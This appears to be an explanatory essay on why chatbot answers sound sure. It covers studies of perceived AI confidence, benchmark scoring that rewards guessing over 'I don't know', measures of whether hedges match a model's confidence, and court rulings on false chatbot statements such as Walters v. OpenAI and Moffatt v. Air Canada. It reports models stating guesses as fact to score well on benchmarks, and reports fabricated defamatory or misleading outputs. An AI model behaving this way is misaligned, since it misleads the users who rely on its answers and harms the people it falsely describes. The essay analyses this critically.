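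Because both agents were algorithms, a general attitude to machines can't explain this difference. It shows that beliefs about an agent's accuracy can affect how confident it seems, even when its behaviour no longer supports those beliefs. But the effect was modest. A 25-point difference in past accuracy produced a difference of less than 4 points in perceived confidence. Colombatto and Fleming think a more general tendency to see AI as confident probably contributes to the larger differences in their visual experiments.

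These agents selected options without using any words, so participants could not have inferred confidence from a missing hedge. The experiments therefore support the explanation that people already believe machines are competent and confident, not that they draw an implicature from plain wording. Of the two sources of overestimation, the experiments concern the reader's starting point rather than her beliefs about when the machine hedges. A woman who already thinks computers are good with dates may take her chatbot to be sure of 1932 however it words the answer.

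The agents did share one signal with chatbots, their response speed. In every experiment where response times varied and participants rated confidence, people judged an agent more confident when it chose quickly. A chatbot that gives a date within a second or two may seem sure for the same reason, whether or not it hedges.

### From seeming sure to being trusted

In Colombatto and Fleming's remaining experiment, 52 people tried to find the striped pattern, learned what another participant or a computer algorithm had chosen, and could then change their answer. When the advice contradicted their first choice, they were considerably more likely to switch if it came from the algorithm, although both advisers' accuracy came from the same source. Participants didn't rate the advisers' confidence, so we can't tell whether they switched because the algorithm seemed more confident or just because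 they thought it was more likely to be right.

People's trust in an AI system can also grow as they use it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. In one study, 200 people could choose to see advice from GPT-4. In another, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

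Colombatto and colleagues had removed a key planning step from each piece of advice. People who chose to see the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check it thoroughly and missed important information. The researchers didn't compare plain and hedged advice, so they can't say how much the wording contributed. But if reading unverified advice is enough to raise people's confidence in a system, a user may increasingly expect its answers to be right even if she never finds out how often they are.

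## What stands behind a chatbot's plain answer

People in the Marvin and puzzle experiments mostly relied on unhedged answers. That would be sensible if chatbots answered plainly only when they had good grounds. But the way developers train and test chatbots can produce guesses worded exactly like well-known facts, so an answer like "It opened in 1932" could be either.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking a hard exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns no less than a blank, a student who doesn't know should always guess. Developers compare their models on similar tests, called benchmarks. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine marked each answer as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". (Three of the four researchers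 worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.)

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Unless *p* is zero, answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know"; a guess with a 5% chance of being right, for example, earns an average of 0.05 points.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. The average score for answering is then:

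*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, and the *pt* terms cancel, which leaves *p* > *t*. So answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is higher than the target.

If the target is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at anything above 67%.)

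| Chance that the answer is right | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Scoring explains why a model would guess when it doesn't know something, but not why its knowledge has gaps. Kalai and colleagues argue that these gaps are unavoidable after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday or the opening date of a local bridge. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different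 wrong dates in three attempts.

The exam argument explains why a model answers when it could have declined, but it explains less well why the answer has no hedge. Kalai and colleagues say that right-or-wrong marking gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty, but a marker looking only for the correct year might well accept "I think it opened in 1932". Their proof concerns answers that decline the question altogether.

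Chatbots probably omit hedges for other reasons too, including that the people who rate answers during training prefer plain wording. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) adds that models first learn from authoritative internet text, which rarely expresses doubt. Developers can't easily correct this by training a model on examples of hedged answers, because the examples stay the same while the facts that deserve a hedge depend on what that model has learned at that point in its training. If an example answers "I don't know" about a date the model has already learned, it trains the model to express doubt where there is none.

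### An exam answer read as an assertion

An examiner who reads "1932" on a student's paper doesn't conclude that the student is sure, because she knows the marking scheme rewarded guessing. Someone who found the same page with no sign that it came from an exam wouldn't know to discount the answer.

The woman with the plaque is in the second person's position. Kalai and colleagues write that language models are always in "test-taking" mode, but she can't see that from her screen. She asked a practical question and got a reply that looks like one from a colleague. Her colleague also learned to answer questions at school, but he has since found that people remember when he is confidently wrong. Kalai and colleagues think people learn to admit doubt from this experience outside the classroom, and that most tests of language models contain nothing like it.

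Exam bluffs also tend to be specific. A student who is guessing writes "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn" because only an exact date can earn the mark. A reader who expects ordinary cooperation will take that exactness as a sign of good evidence.

A confidence target would make a chatbot's plain answers more informative, but only to readers who knew the target. If the chatbot reliably declined to answer whenever its chance of being right was below 75%, these readers could infer that any answer it gave had at least a 75% chance of being right. That might be high enough for a conversation about local history but too low for the text of a plaque.

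### How often models guess instead of declining

The same researchers later measured how often leading models guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models from late 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They also tried a simple check in which each model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't.

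The first three columns of figures show the results without the check. They follow from the published scores, because a model's error rate is exactly the difference between its score with no penalty for errors and its score with a one-point penalty. Some figures may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
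| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

When they didn't have the right answer to a SimpleQA question, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 nearly always gave a wrong one, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about half the time. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, such as the years a Mexican general was vice president, so these error rates are higher than users would see with everyday questions.

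The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5's errors fell by 30 percentage points and its right answers by 7. So the systems' behaviour contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but someone reading a single answer couldn't see it. All four models scored worse with the check on the usual measure, the percentage of right answers, which gives a developer a reason not to use it.

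Telling the models how they would be scored helped somewhat. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question spelled out an equivalent reward for declining. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, and each would have done better by always answering "I don't know". The experiment changed only the instructions, so it doesn't show how a model would behave if developers had used such penalties throughout its training.

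A different benchmark, AA-Omniscience, covers models from 2026. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't get right. The website Live in the Future reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and companies have released newer models since. The site also misreads them when it says that GPT-5.5 gave about 1.5 wrong answers for every right one. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, which is 37% of all questions. It therefore gave about two wrong answers for every three right ones.

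Even so, the gap between 36% and 86% is large enough that a reader who learns how readily one company's chatbot guesses can't assume another's is similar.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the exam argument, says that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Yona and colleagues reply that abstaining discards many right answers, because a model's confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers well enough. They simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and had a confidence signal of typical quality. Cutting its errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. Hedging would avoid this loss, since the reader would still see an uncertain answer like "1932", marked as doubtful.

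### Measuring the gap between wording and confidence

For hedges to do that job, they have to appear on the right answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised a way to measure whether they do. It compares two numbers for each claim *A* in a reply:

- Decisiveness, dec(*A*), is the probability that someone judging only from the reply would give to the claim being true. A language model estimates it from the wording.
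- Confidence, conf(*A*), is an estimate of backing confidence. The researchers ask the question 20 more times and calculate the proportion of new answers that don't contradict the claim.

If a reply contains *n* claims, its faithfulness is:

1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |dec(*A*) − conf(*A*)|

Suppose a chatbot replies "It opened in 1932", and 12 of the 20 new answers give a different year. The confidence is 8/20 = 0.4. The plain sentence has a decisiveness of about 1, so the faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.4| = 0.4. If the chatbot had said "It may have opened in 1932, but I'm not sure", with a decisiveness of 0.45, the faithfulness would have been 0.95. Needless hedging also lowers the score. The same hedged reply would score only 0.45 if all 20 new answers had agreed on 1932.

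To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged these scores so that each level of confidence counted equally. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, and confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 average 0.5. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) note in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* that a model would score close to 0 only if it hedged when confident and spoke plainly when guessing.

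In 2024, five models from OpenAI and Google scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. None of them hedged, although their answers often changed when the researchers asked again. Instructions to hedge when uncertain raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, but the link between hedging and confidence was still weak. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and plainly stated some that they gave inconsistently.

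These scores depend on treating a plain sentence as fully decisive. Readers may not fully believe it, particularly if they already distrust chatbots, and the gap between wording and confidence would then be smaller than the scores suggest. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, object that Yona and colleagues checked their decisiveness scores against human ratings of only 18 phrases. Tao and colleagues collected ratings for a much wider range of hedged sentences. Even with GPT-5 as the judge, the older scoring method was off from people's average ratings by about 17 points out of 100, while a small model they trained on human ratings was off by about 7.

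### Newer models

Tao and colleagues used their own scoring to compare how well a model's wording and the agreement between its repeated answers separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They used the discrimination measure from the previous section, on which 0.5 is chance. The figures are for GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

| Benchmark | Wording, ordinary prompt | Wording, told to hedge when uncertain | Agreement between repeated answers |
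|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

On NQ-Open and PopQA, a reader could learn almost nothing from GPT-5 mini's ordinary wording about which answers were right, although its repeated answers to the same question were quite informative. SimpleQA was an exception, perhaps because the model often declined questions there and Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as zero confidence. Instructing the model to hedge made its wording more informative on all three benchmarks, but few users would think to do so.

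A hedge could still be useful if a model used it consistently in its own way. Someone who learned that a certain chatbot says "perhaps" when it is fairly confident could adjust, as people adjusted to the cautious speaker in the gumball experiments. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models are consistent enough for this. They told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence, again estimated from repeated answers, across the sentences that contained it. They treated the absence of a hedge as another marker with its own average.

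Within one set of questions, a marker's average confidence predicted the confidence behind new sentences fairly well, with a typical error for GPT-5 of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one set of questions to a different set, GPT-5's error rose to 0.26. A reader who had learned how much confidence GPT-5's plain statements reflect on history questions might therefore badly misjudge how much they reflect on medical ones.

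Most models ranked their markers in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this consistency came from plain sentences. When Liu and Cohan compared only the hedges, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models apparently distinguished plain statements from hedged ones more reliably than they distinguished "probably" from "possibly". So a missing hedge can carry some information, at least when somebody has told the model to hedge.

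### Whether "confidence" names anything stable

All these comparisons assume that a system has a definite level of confidence for its words to match, but it may not. When the woman's colleague says "1932", it makes sense to ask how sure he was, even if nobody finds out. A language model contains many quantities that a researcher could call its confidence, and if these differ, there may be no fact about how sure the model was.

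Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that they do disagree. The study examined models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and estimated their confidence in each step by three methods. One used the model's internal activity and word probabilities, another used word probabilities alone, and the third had the model redo each step ten times and counted how many new versions were consistent with the original. The table gives the average results for one model, QwQ-32B, on two sets of questions.

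| Questions | Answers right | Confidence from internal activity | Confidence from word probabilities | Confidence from repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 82% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Very hard expert questions | 11% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The first method measured higher confidence on the expert questions, which the model nearly always got wrong, while the other two measured higher confidence on the legal questions. Different scales could explain why one method gives higher numbers than another, but not why the methods rank the two sets of questions differently.

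Yona and colleagues suggest defining a model's confidence by how consistently it answers, which avoids guessing at its inner life. "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. Anyone can test this by repeating the question. Knowing this is useful because studies they review found that various confidence measures, including ones based on repeated answers, typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

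This is a good reply for short factual questions. A given chatbot would answer "1932" with some definite frequency, and that frequency bears on whether to order the plaque. The reply is less convincing for long chains of reasoning, where it is often unclear whether two versions of a step mean the same thing.

Even for short questions, the result depends on how the test is done. If a system always picks the likeliest next word, it will give the same answer every time, even if that answer had a probability of only 0.4. Answers can also vary because the question is unclear. If the town has two bridges, a model that can date both correctly may switch between the two dates, and "I'm not sure" would be a misleading way to report that. Yona and colleagues accept that a single number can't distinguish these cases, and say that a good hedge would need to reflect the source of the doubt.

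### Standards for chatbots and the norms they resemble

Researchers and developers have proposed several standards for what a chatbot should say when it might be wrong. Each resembles one or more of the norms of assertion that philosophers have proposed for people, though none is exactly such a norm.

The confidence target is closest to Mandelkern and Dorst's view that speakers may assert whatever is likely enough, but it improves on that view by setting how likely is enough. If the target varied with the stakes, it would resemble Goldberg's norm, whose standard depends on the conversation.

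OpenAI has published a ranking in which a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues rightly call this vague. If a correct answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, the ranking requires only that a wrong answer score below 0. A penalty of 0.01 would make almost any guess worthwhile, and a penalty of 99 would rule out answers less than 99% likely to be right, yet both fit the ranking. The ranking most resembles the truth norm, because it depends on whether an answer is true and not on the grounds for it.

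Yona and colleagues call their goal faithful uncertainty: the wording of each claim should match the confidence behind it. This is like a belief norm that comes in degrees. A chatbot that consistently gave the wrong date and stated it plainly would meet this standard, and they call such errors "honest mistakes". Ordinary people might be less lenient, since few accepted Carlos's sincere hunch about the departure gate.

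In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) adapt Grice's maxims for conversations between people and AI systems. Their maxim of quality has two parts, truthfulness and honesty. Truthfulness requires a response to be factual and have adequate evidence behind it whenever possible, which combines the truth norm with something like justified belief. Honesty requires the response to reflect what the speaker knows to be true, which is closer to the knowledge norm.

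Judging a chatbot's honesty again raises the question of whether it has anything like beliefs. Miehling and colleagues mention earlier researchers who wanted to judge AI systems only on truthfulness, to avoid attributing beliefs to them. Miehling and colleagues require both truthfulness and honesty, because they think experiments have found internal states that work enough like beliefs to be useful. A standard based on truth alone would be easier to check, but it would not distinguish a lucky guess from a well-supported answer.

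They also add two maxims, benevolence and transparency. Benevolence is about avoiding harm. Transparency requires the speaker to make clear any limits in its expertise, evidence, experience or context. This is more a duty to hedge than a condition on assertion. Grice had no separate maxim for it, perhaps because he expected speakers with weak evidence to say so or keep quiet.

| Standard | Nearest norm | What a plain answer would tell a reader if the chatbot complied |
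|---|---|---|
| Confidence target | Likely enough | The estimated chance of being right is above the target |
| OpenAI's ranking | Truth | The answer seemed worth the risk, by an unstated standard |
| Faithful uncertainty | Belief, in degrees | The chatbot would probably give the same answer again |
| Miehling and colleagues' quality | Truth and justified belief, with knowledge for honesty | The answer has good evidence behind it, and the system's internal state agrees with it |
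| Miehling and colleagues' transparency | None directly | The chatbot has no important limitation to mention |

The standards differ on what a chatbot should do when it is 60% sure of the bridge's date. With a target of 75%, it should decline to answer. Under OpenAI's ranking, it could give the date plainly or decline, depending on how bad a wrong answer would be. Faithful uncertainty and transparency both call for something like "I think it opened in 1932", which gives the woman the date and a reason to check it.

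Training can discourage a model from meeting any of these standards. Miehling and colleagues describe Google's LaMDA model answering "I don't know" to the question "What is your favorite island in the world?" The reply was accurate, since a language model has no favourite island in the way a person might, but raters often gave it negative feedback.

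## Whether warnings and hedges cancel the implied confidence

Chatbots often come with a standing notice that they can make mistakes. A speaker can remove the impression that he is sure by adding "though I'm not certain", so perhaps a notice can do the same for all of a chatbot's answers at once.

### One notice for every answer

Suppose the colleague hangs a sign on his office door that reads "I can make mistakes". The woman with the plaque sees it, asks about the bridge, and hears "It opened in 1932." The sign is true, but it hardly changes how sure he seems of this particular date, because people who know they are fallible are still sure of plenty of things. Authors often admit in a preface that their book must contain errors, and readers still assume that the author believes each sentence in it. (Philosophers call this the preface paradox, because it seems reasonable to believe every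 sentence in the book and also to believe that at least one of them is false.)

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is mainly about its competence. It gives readers a reason to lower their estimate of how often the chatbot is right, but no information about when it hedges. To cancel the confidence implied by an unhedged statement, the notice would have to describe the chatbot's wording, for example "This system states guesses and well-established facts in the same way."

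Even this better notice would leave her with the same expectation for every answer. For the invented machine in the worked example, a perfectly effective notice would lower her expectation to the machine's overall accuracy, 76.5%. That is too low for the answers the machine is sure of, which are right 95% of the time, and far too high for its guesses, which are right 40% of the time. She would have to check every answer or accept the guesses along with the rest.

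A hedge on a single statement avoids this problem because it shows her which date to check. As a third option, the company could announce a convention, such as "The chatbot answers plainly only when it is at least 90% sure", and train the chatbot to follow it. The table compares these policies for the invented machine, assuming that only the answers it is sure of pass the 90% mark.

| Policy | Share of answers that are plain | Plain answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right |
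|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice, no hedges | 100% | 76.5% | None given |
| Hedges roughly as people do | 56% | 89% | 61% |
| Plain only when at least 90% sure | 50% | 95% | 58% |
| Hedges everything | 0% | None given | 76.5% |

The convention sorts the answers best, and the reader doesn't have to work out why the chatbot left out "I think", because the company has told her what a plain answer means. The convention resembles the confidence target that Kalai and colleagues proposed, except that it governs how the chatbot words an answer instead of whether it answers.

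But a rule about confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an overconfident machine could follow it exactly and still mislead people. The rule also helps only readers who know about it. If the woman pastes "It opened in 1932" into an email to the engraver, he sees the sentence without the rule. A hedge in the sentence itself is more likely to reach him.

### How much doubt a hedge conveys

Hedges on single answers change what readers think. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem, Kelly and colleagues cite several studies in which people adjusted their view of whether a model was right when its answers expressed uncertainty. One is a 2024 paper by Kim, Liao and colleagues, whose title begins "I'm Not Sure, But...", on how expressions of uncertainty affect people's reliance and trust.

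The size of the adjustment can be out of proportion to what the hedge literally means. In the Marvin trivia game, where people saw only the opening of each reply, Zhou and colleagues tested many close variants:

| Opening of Marvin's reply | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
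| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |

Someone who is 95% sure of an answer can truthfully say that he isn't 100% sure. Yet only one of the 25 participants relied on Marvin when he opened that way. They presumably reasoned that a speaker who mentions his doubts must have serious ones, though "maybe" will have contributed too. A hedge therefore cancels the implied certainty, but it can also carry an implicature of its own, which leads listeners to think the speaker is much less confident than he is.

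Models favour blunt hedges. Zhou and colleagues counted the expressions of doubt that chat models produced and found "I'm not sure" 2,338 times, "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times, "not completely sure" 606 times and "not 100% sure" 336 times.

If the invented machine hedged as people do, 61% of its hedged answers would be right, but readers who relied on only 4% of its hedged answers would pass over nearly all the right ones. In Marvin's game, people who didn't rely on an answer could look it up later, so a needless hedge would only make them do some extra work. Someone who can't check, or doesn't bother, loses the correct answer.

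### Different readings of "likely"

Milder words such as "probably" and "likely" might avoid the overreaction if the chatbot and its readers mean roughly the same thing by them. Belem and colleagues tested how closely models' readings of such words match people's. They showed 94 people sentences about someone else's opinion, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how probable that person thought the event was. The sentences used 14 expressions of uncertainty and made claims that participants couldn't check, such as that somebody's boss has two pets, so that their own knowledge wouldn't affect their answers.

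Belem and colleagues then gave ten language models the same task and scored each model's answer by the proportion of human answers that matched it. For example, if 30% of the human answers for "likely" were 70%, a model that also answered 70% would score 0.30. Seven of the ten models gave answers much like people's by this measure.

The models did worse when the statements were about facts they might have learned in training, such as the capital of Peru. Whether a statement was true affected their estimates of the speaker's confidence much more than it affected people's estimates. The models' estimates partly reflected how likely the models rated the claim, instead of how sure the speaker was.

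In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages, in each of which scientists believed something to be "probable". The headline on climate change said that scientists "conclude" that humans are the primary driver, while the one on vaccines and autism said that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The weaker wording about vaccines is hard to object to, since the claim is false, but someone who read only the headlines would think that one team was far surer than the other. A plain statement in a chatbot's summary may therefore have replaced a hedge in the source.

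Kejriwal (2026), in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, describes a study that found larger differences between models and people. They agreed on extreme words such as "impossible" but diverged sharply on hedges such as "maybe". For example, he says, a model might use "likely" for a probability of 80% while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. The models' estimates also often shifted when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English, and often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she". These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Belem and colleagues, because a model can match people's typical reading of most expressions and still differ widely from it on a few.

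Kejriwal gives the example of a doctor who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" when the model uses that word for a higher probability than she assumes. The hedge again conveys too much doubt, here about whether the side effect will occur, though a mismatch could equally go the other way. A company could publish the range of probabilities that each word stands for, but this would be another announced convention, and it wouldn't help a doctor who hadn't read it.

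### Hedging everything

If a chatbot hedges every answer in the same way, readers can't tell which answers are doubtful. A company worried about complaints might still prefer this, but "I think" at the start of every sentence would only be a general disclaimer repeated each time.

Hedges lose most of their value to readers well before the machine hedges everything. Suppose it hedges all its guesses and leanings and also nine in ten of the answers it is sure of. Its rare plain answers, 5% of the total, are right 95% of the time, so a reader can learn a lot from one. But its hedged answers are now right 75.5% of the time, almost the same as its answers overall, so she learns very little from a hedge. She has every reason to start skipping over hedges, and she will then also skip the one she needs when the machine really is guessing at the bridge's date.

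### A journalist who knew better

Courts have started to decide whether blanket warnings protect the company. When someone sues over a false statement, a judge often has to decide how a reasonable reader would have understood it, and a warning may affect the judge's decision.

The best-known ruling on this question is Walters v. OpenAI, from a state court in Georgia. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial.

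Georgia law required Walters to show that the statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts" about him (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it that way.

It had several reasons, which Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* sets out. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users, including in its terms of use, that ChatGPT might be inaccurate. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the document he had linked to, and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He could compare the summary with the real complaint, and within about 90 minutes he worked out that the accusation was false.

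The case didn't test a standing notice on its own, because Riehl also saw the remarks about the link and the date. Those remarks concerned this particular summary, so they were closer to a hedge on a single statement and gave him a much better reason to doubt it than a general warning could. The woman with the plaque gets only a plain "1932" and a general notice somewhere on the screen.

The court's reasoning also fails to distinguish between a warning that makes readers doubt a factual claim and one that stops them from reading it as a factual claim at all. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the court held a user like Riehl wouldn't have believed that the output stated actual facts "without attempting to verify it". But people try to verify something only if they take it as a claim that might be true. AEI, an American think tank, compares OpenAI's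 argument to the defence of a crude joke about the preacher Jerry Falwell, which the courts did not treat as a statement of fact. Nobody needed to look anything up to see that it was a joke. Riehl spent 90 minutes on research, which suggests that he read the summary as a factual claim but doubted its accuracy.

Walters made a similar point in his own brief. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his comparison of OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". He argued that libel law would look very different if a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough to avoid liability. The comparison works because the gossip disclaims certainty without withdrawing the accusation. It fits Riehl's case less well, because he had been told specifically that ChatGPT couldn't read the document.

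The court had two further grounds for its decision, and either would have been enough without the finding about meaning. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. The warnings also helped OpenAI on fault. The court rejected the idea that a company is negligent merely because it knows its product can make mistakes, and it cited OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them.

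Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that the decision offers only limited guidance, but he notes that if disclaimers like these were always sufficient, bringing such cases would be pointless. Tedone adds that the court relied heavily on what this particular journalist knew and didn't set a general test based on a "reasonable AI user".

### The airline's own fares

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, depended on a different legal question. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

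The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. Nobody disputed that the chatbot's words were a statement of fact about the airline's policy. The tribunal asked only whether it was reasonable to rely on them, and found that it was. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

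Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's reply contained a link to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected this defense because customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another and shouldn't have to check them against each other. A link to the right answer doesn't give readers a reason to suspect a mistake, even though they could discover it by following the link.

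The tribunal did not have to weigh a disclaimer, because Air Canada referred to some of its contract terms but didn't produce them, and that defence failed for lack of evidence. Assuming competence was also much safer for the customer than it had been for Riehl. An airline should know its own refund policy, and a customer can reasonably expect its website to state it correctly.

### A chatbot that calls itself factual

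In the Hamburg case, the chatbot's description of itself gave readers more reason to trust it. LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, issued an interim order about a post by Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Grok had given a user a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, the one that went to court was Campact, a campaigning association that denied receiving any such money.

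The court held that an average reader would take the post to mean that the association received government funds, and that this was a factual claim. It expected users to give Grok's statements special weight because Grok describes them as fact-based, and it saw no reason to think that users discount them because an AI writes them. It held xAI responsible because the company had adopted the statements by presenting them on its account.

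That finding fits the experiments in which people relied on plain answers, but LG Hamburg cited no evidence about how users read Grok. It also decided the case in urgent proceedings, without an oral hearing. xAI had the burden of supporting the claim about funding and submitted nothing, so the court treated the claim as untrue.

### Google's overviews in Munich

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, considered the argument about warnings more fully in May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Google's search box suggested searching for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam". One summary for that search began by confirming that the business was known for dubious practices. It also linked the publishers to unrelated companies, although none of the web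 pages it cited made that link.

Google argued that users could check the visible sources and generally know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that it made no difference. It compared the users to people who glance at a magazine's front page without reading the article inside. German law already protects the subject of a misleading headline if the headline makes sense on its own. The summary also made sense on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.

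The court added that if everyone treated the summaries as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* reports that an editor at the technology publication The Information considered the decision defensible for this reason. The court's point is a strong objection to any defence based on blanket warnings, because a company can't easily promote a product as a quick way to get answers and also maintain that no sensible person would accept those answers without checking them.

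Some of Google's wording was hedged, with one summary referring to "indications" of scams and another to an "alleged" scam. LG München I still prohibited Google from repeating that there were such indications about the parent company. The court classed the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, but found that it rested on a false factual connection. The hedge made the accusation less forceful but did not change its content.

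The publishers also asked the court to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court refused because neither summary contained that claim, and readers could at most have concluded it for themselves. Under German law, a court can prohibit an implied claim only if it is factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. Otherwise, speakers would have to foresee and reject every conclusion that somebody might reach.

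The German court also considered Google's freedom of expression, but gave it less weight than usual because the summary came from an algorithm and didn't express any person's conviction. It still treated the summary as Google's own statement and held the company answerable for it.

### Which reader the law has in mind

The rulings disagree less than they seem to, because the claimants had to prove different things and the readers had received different warnings.

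| Case | Main question about the reader | Reasons the reader had for doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters, Georgia, 2025 | Could a reader in the journalist's position take it as fact? | General warnings, specific remarks about the document and past experience | OpenAI won |
| Moffatt, British Columbia, 2024 | Was it reasonable to rely on the answer? | A link to a page with the correct policy | Air Canada paid |
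| Campact, Hamburg, 2025 | What would an average reader take the post to mean? | None that the court accepted, and a claim to be fact-based | Interim order against xAI |
| Publishers, Munich, 2026 | Would users treat the summary as complete in itself? | Links to sources, but no warning in the summary | Injunction against Google on most points |

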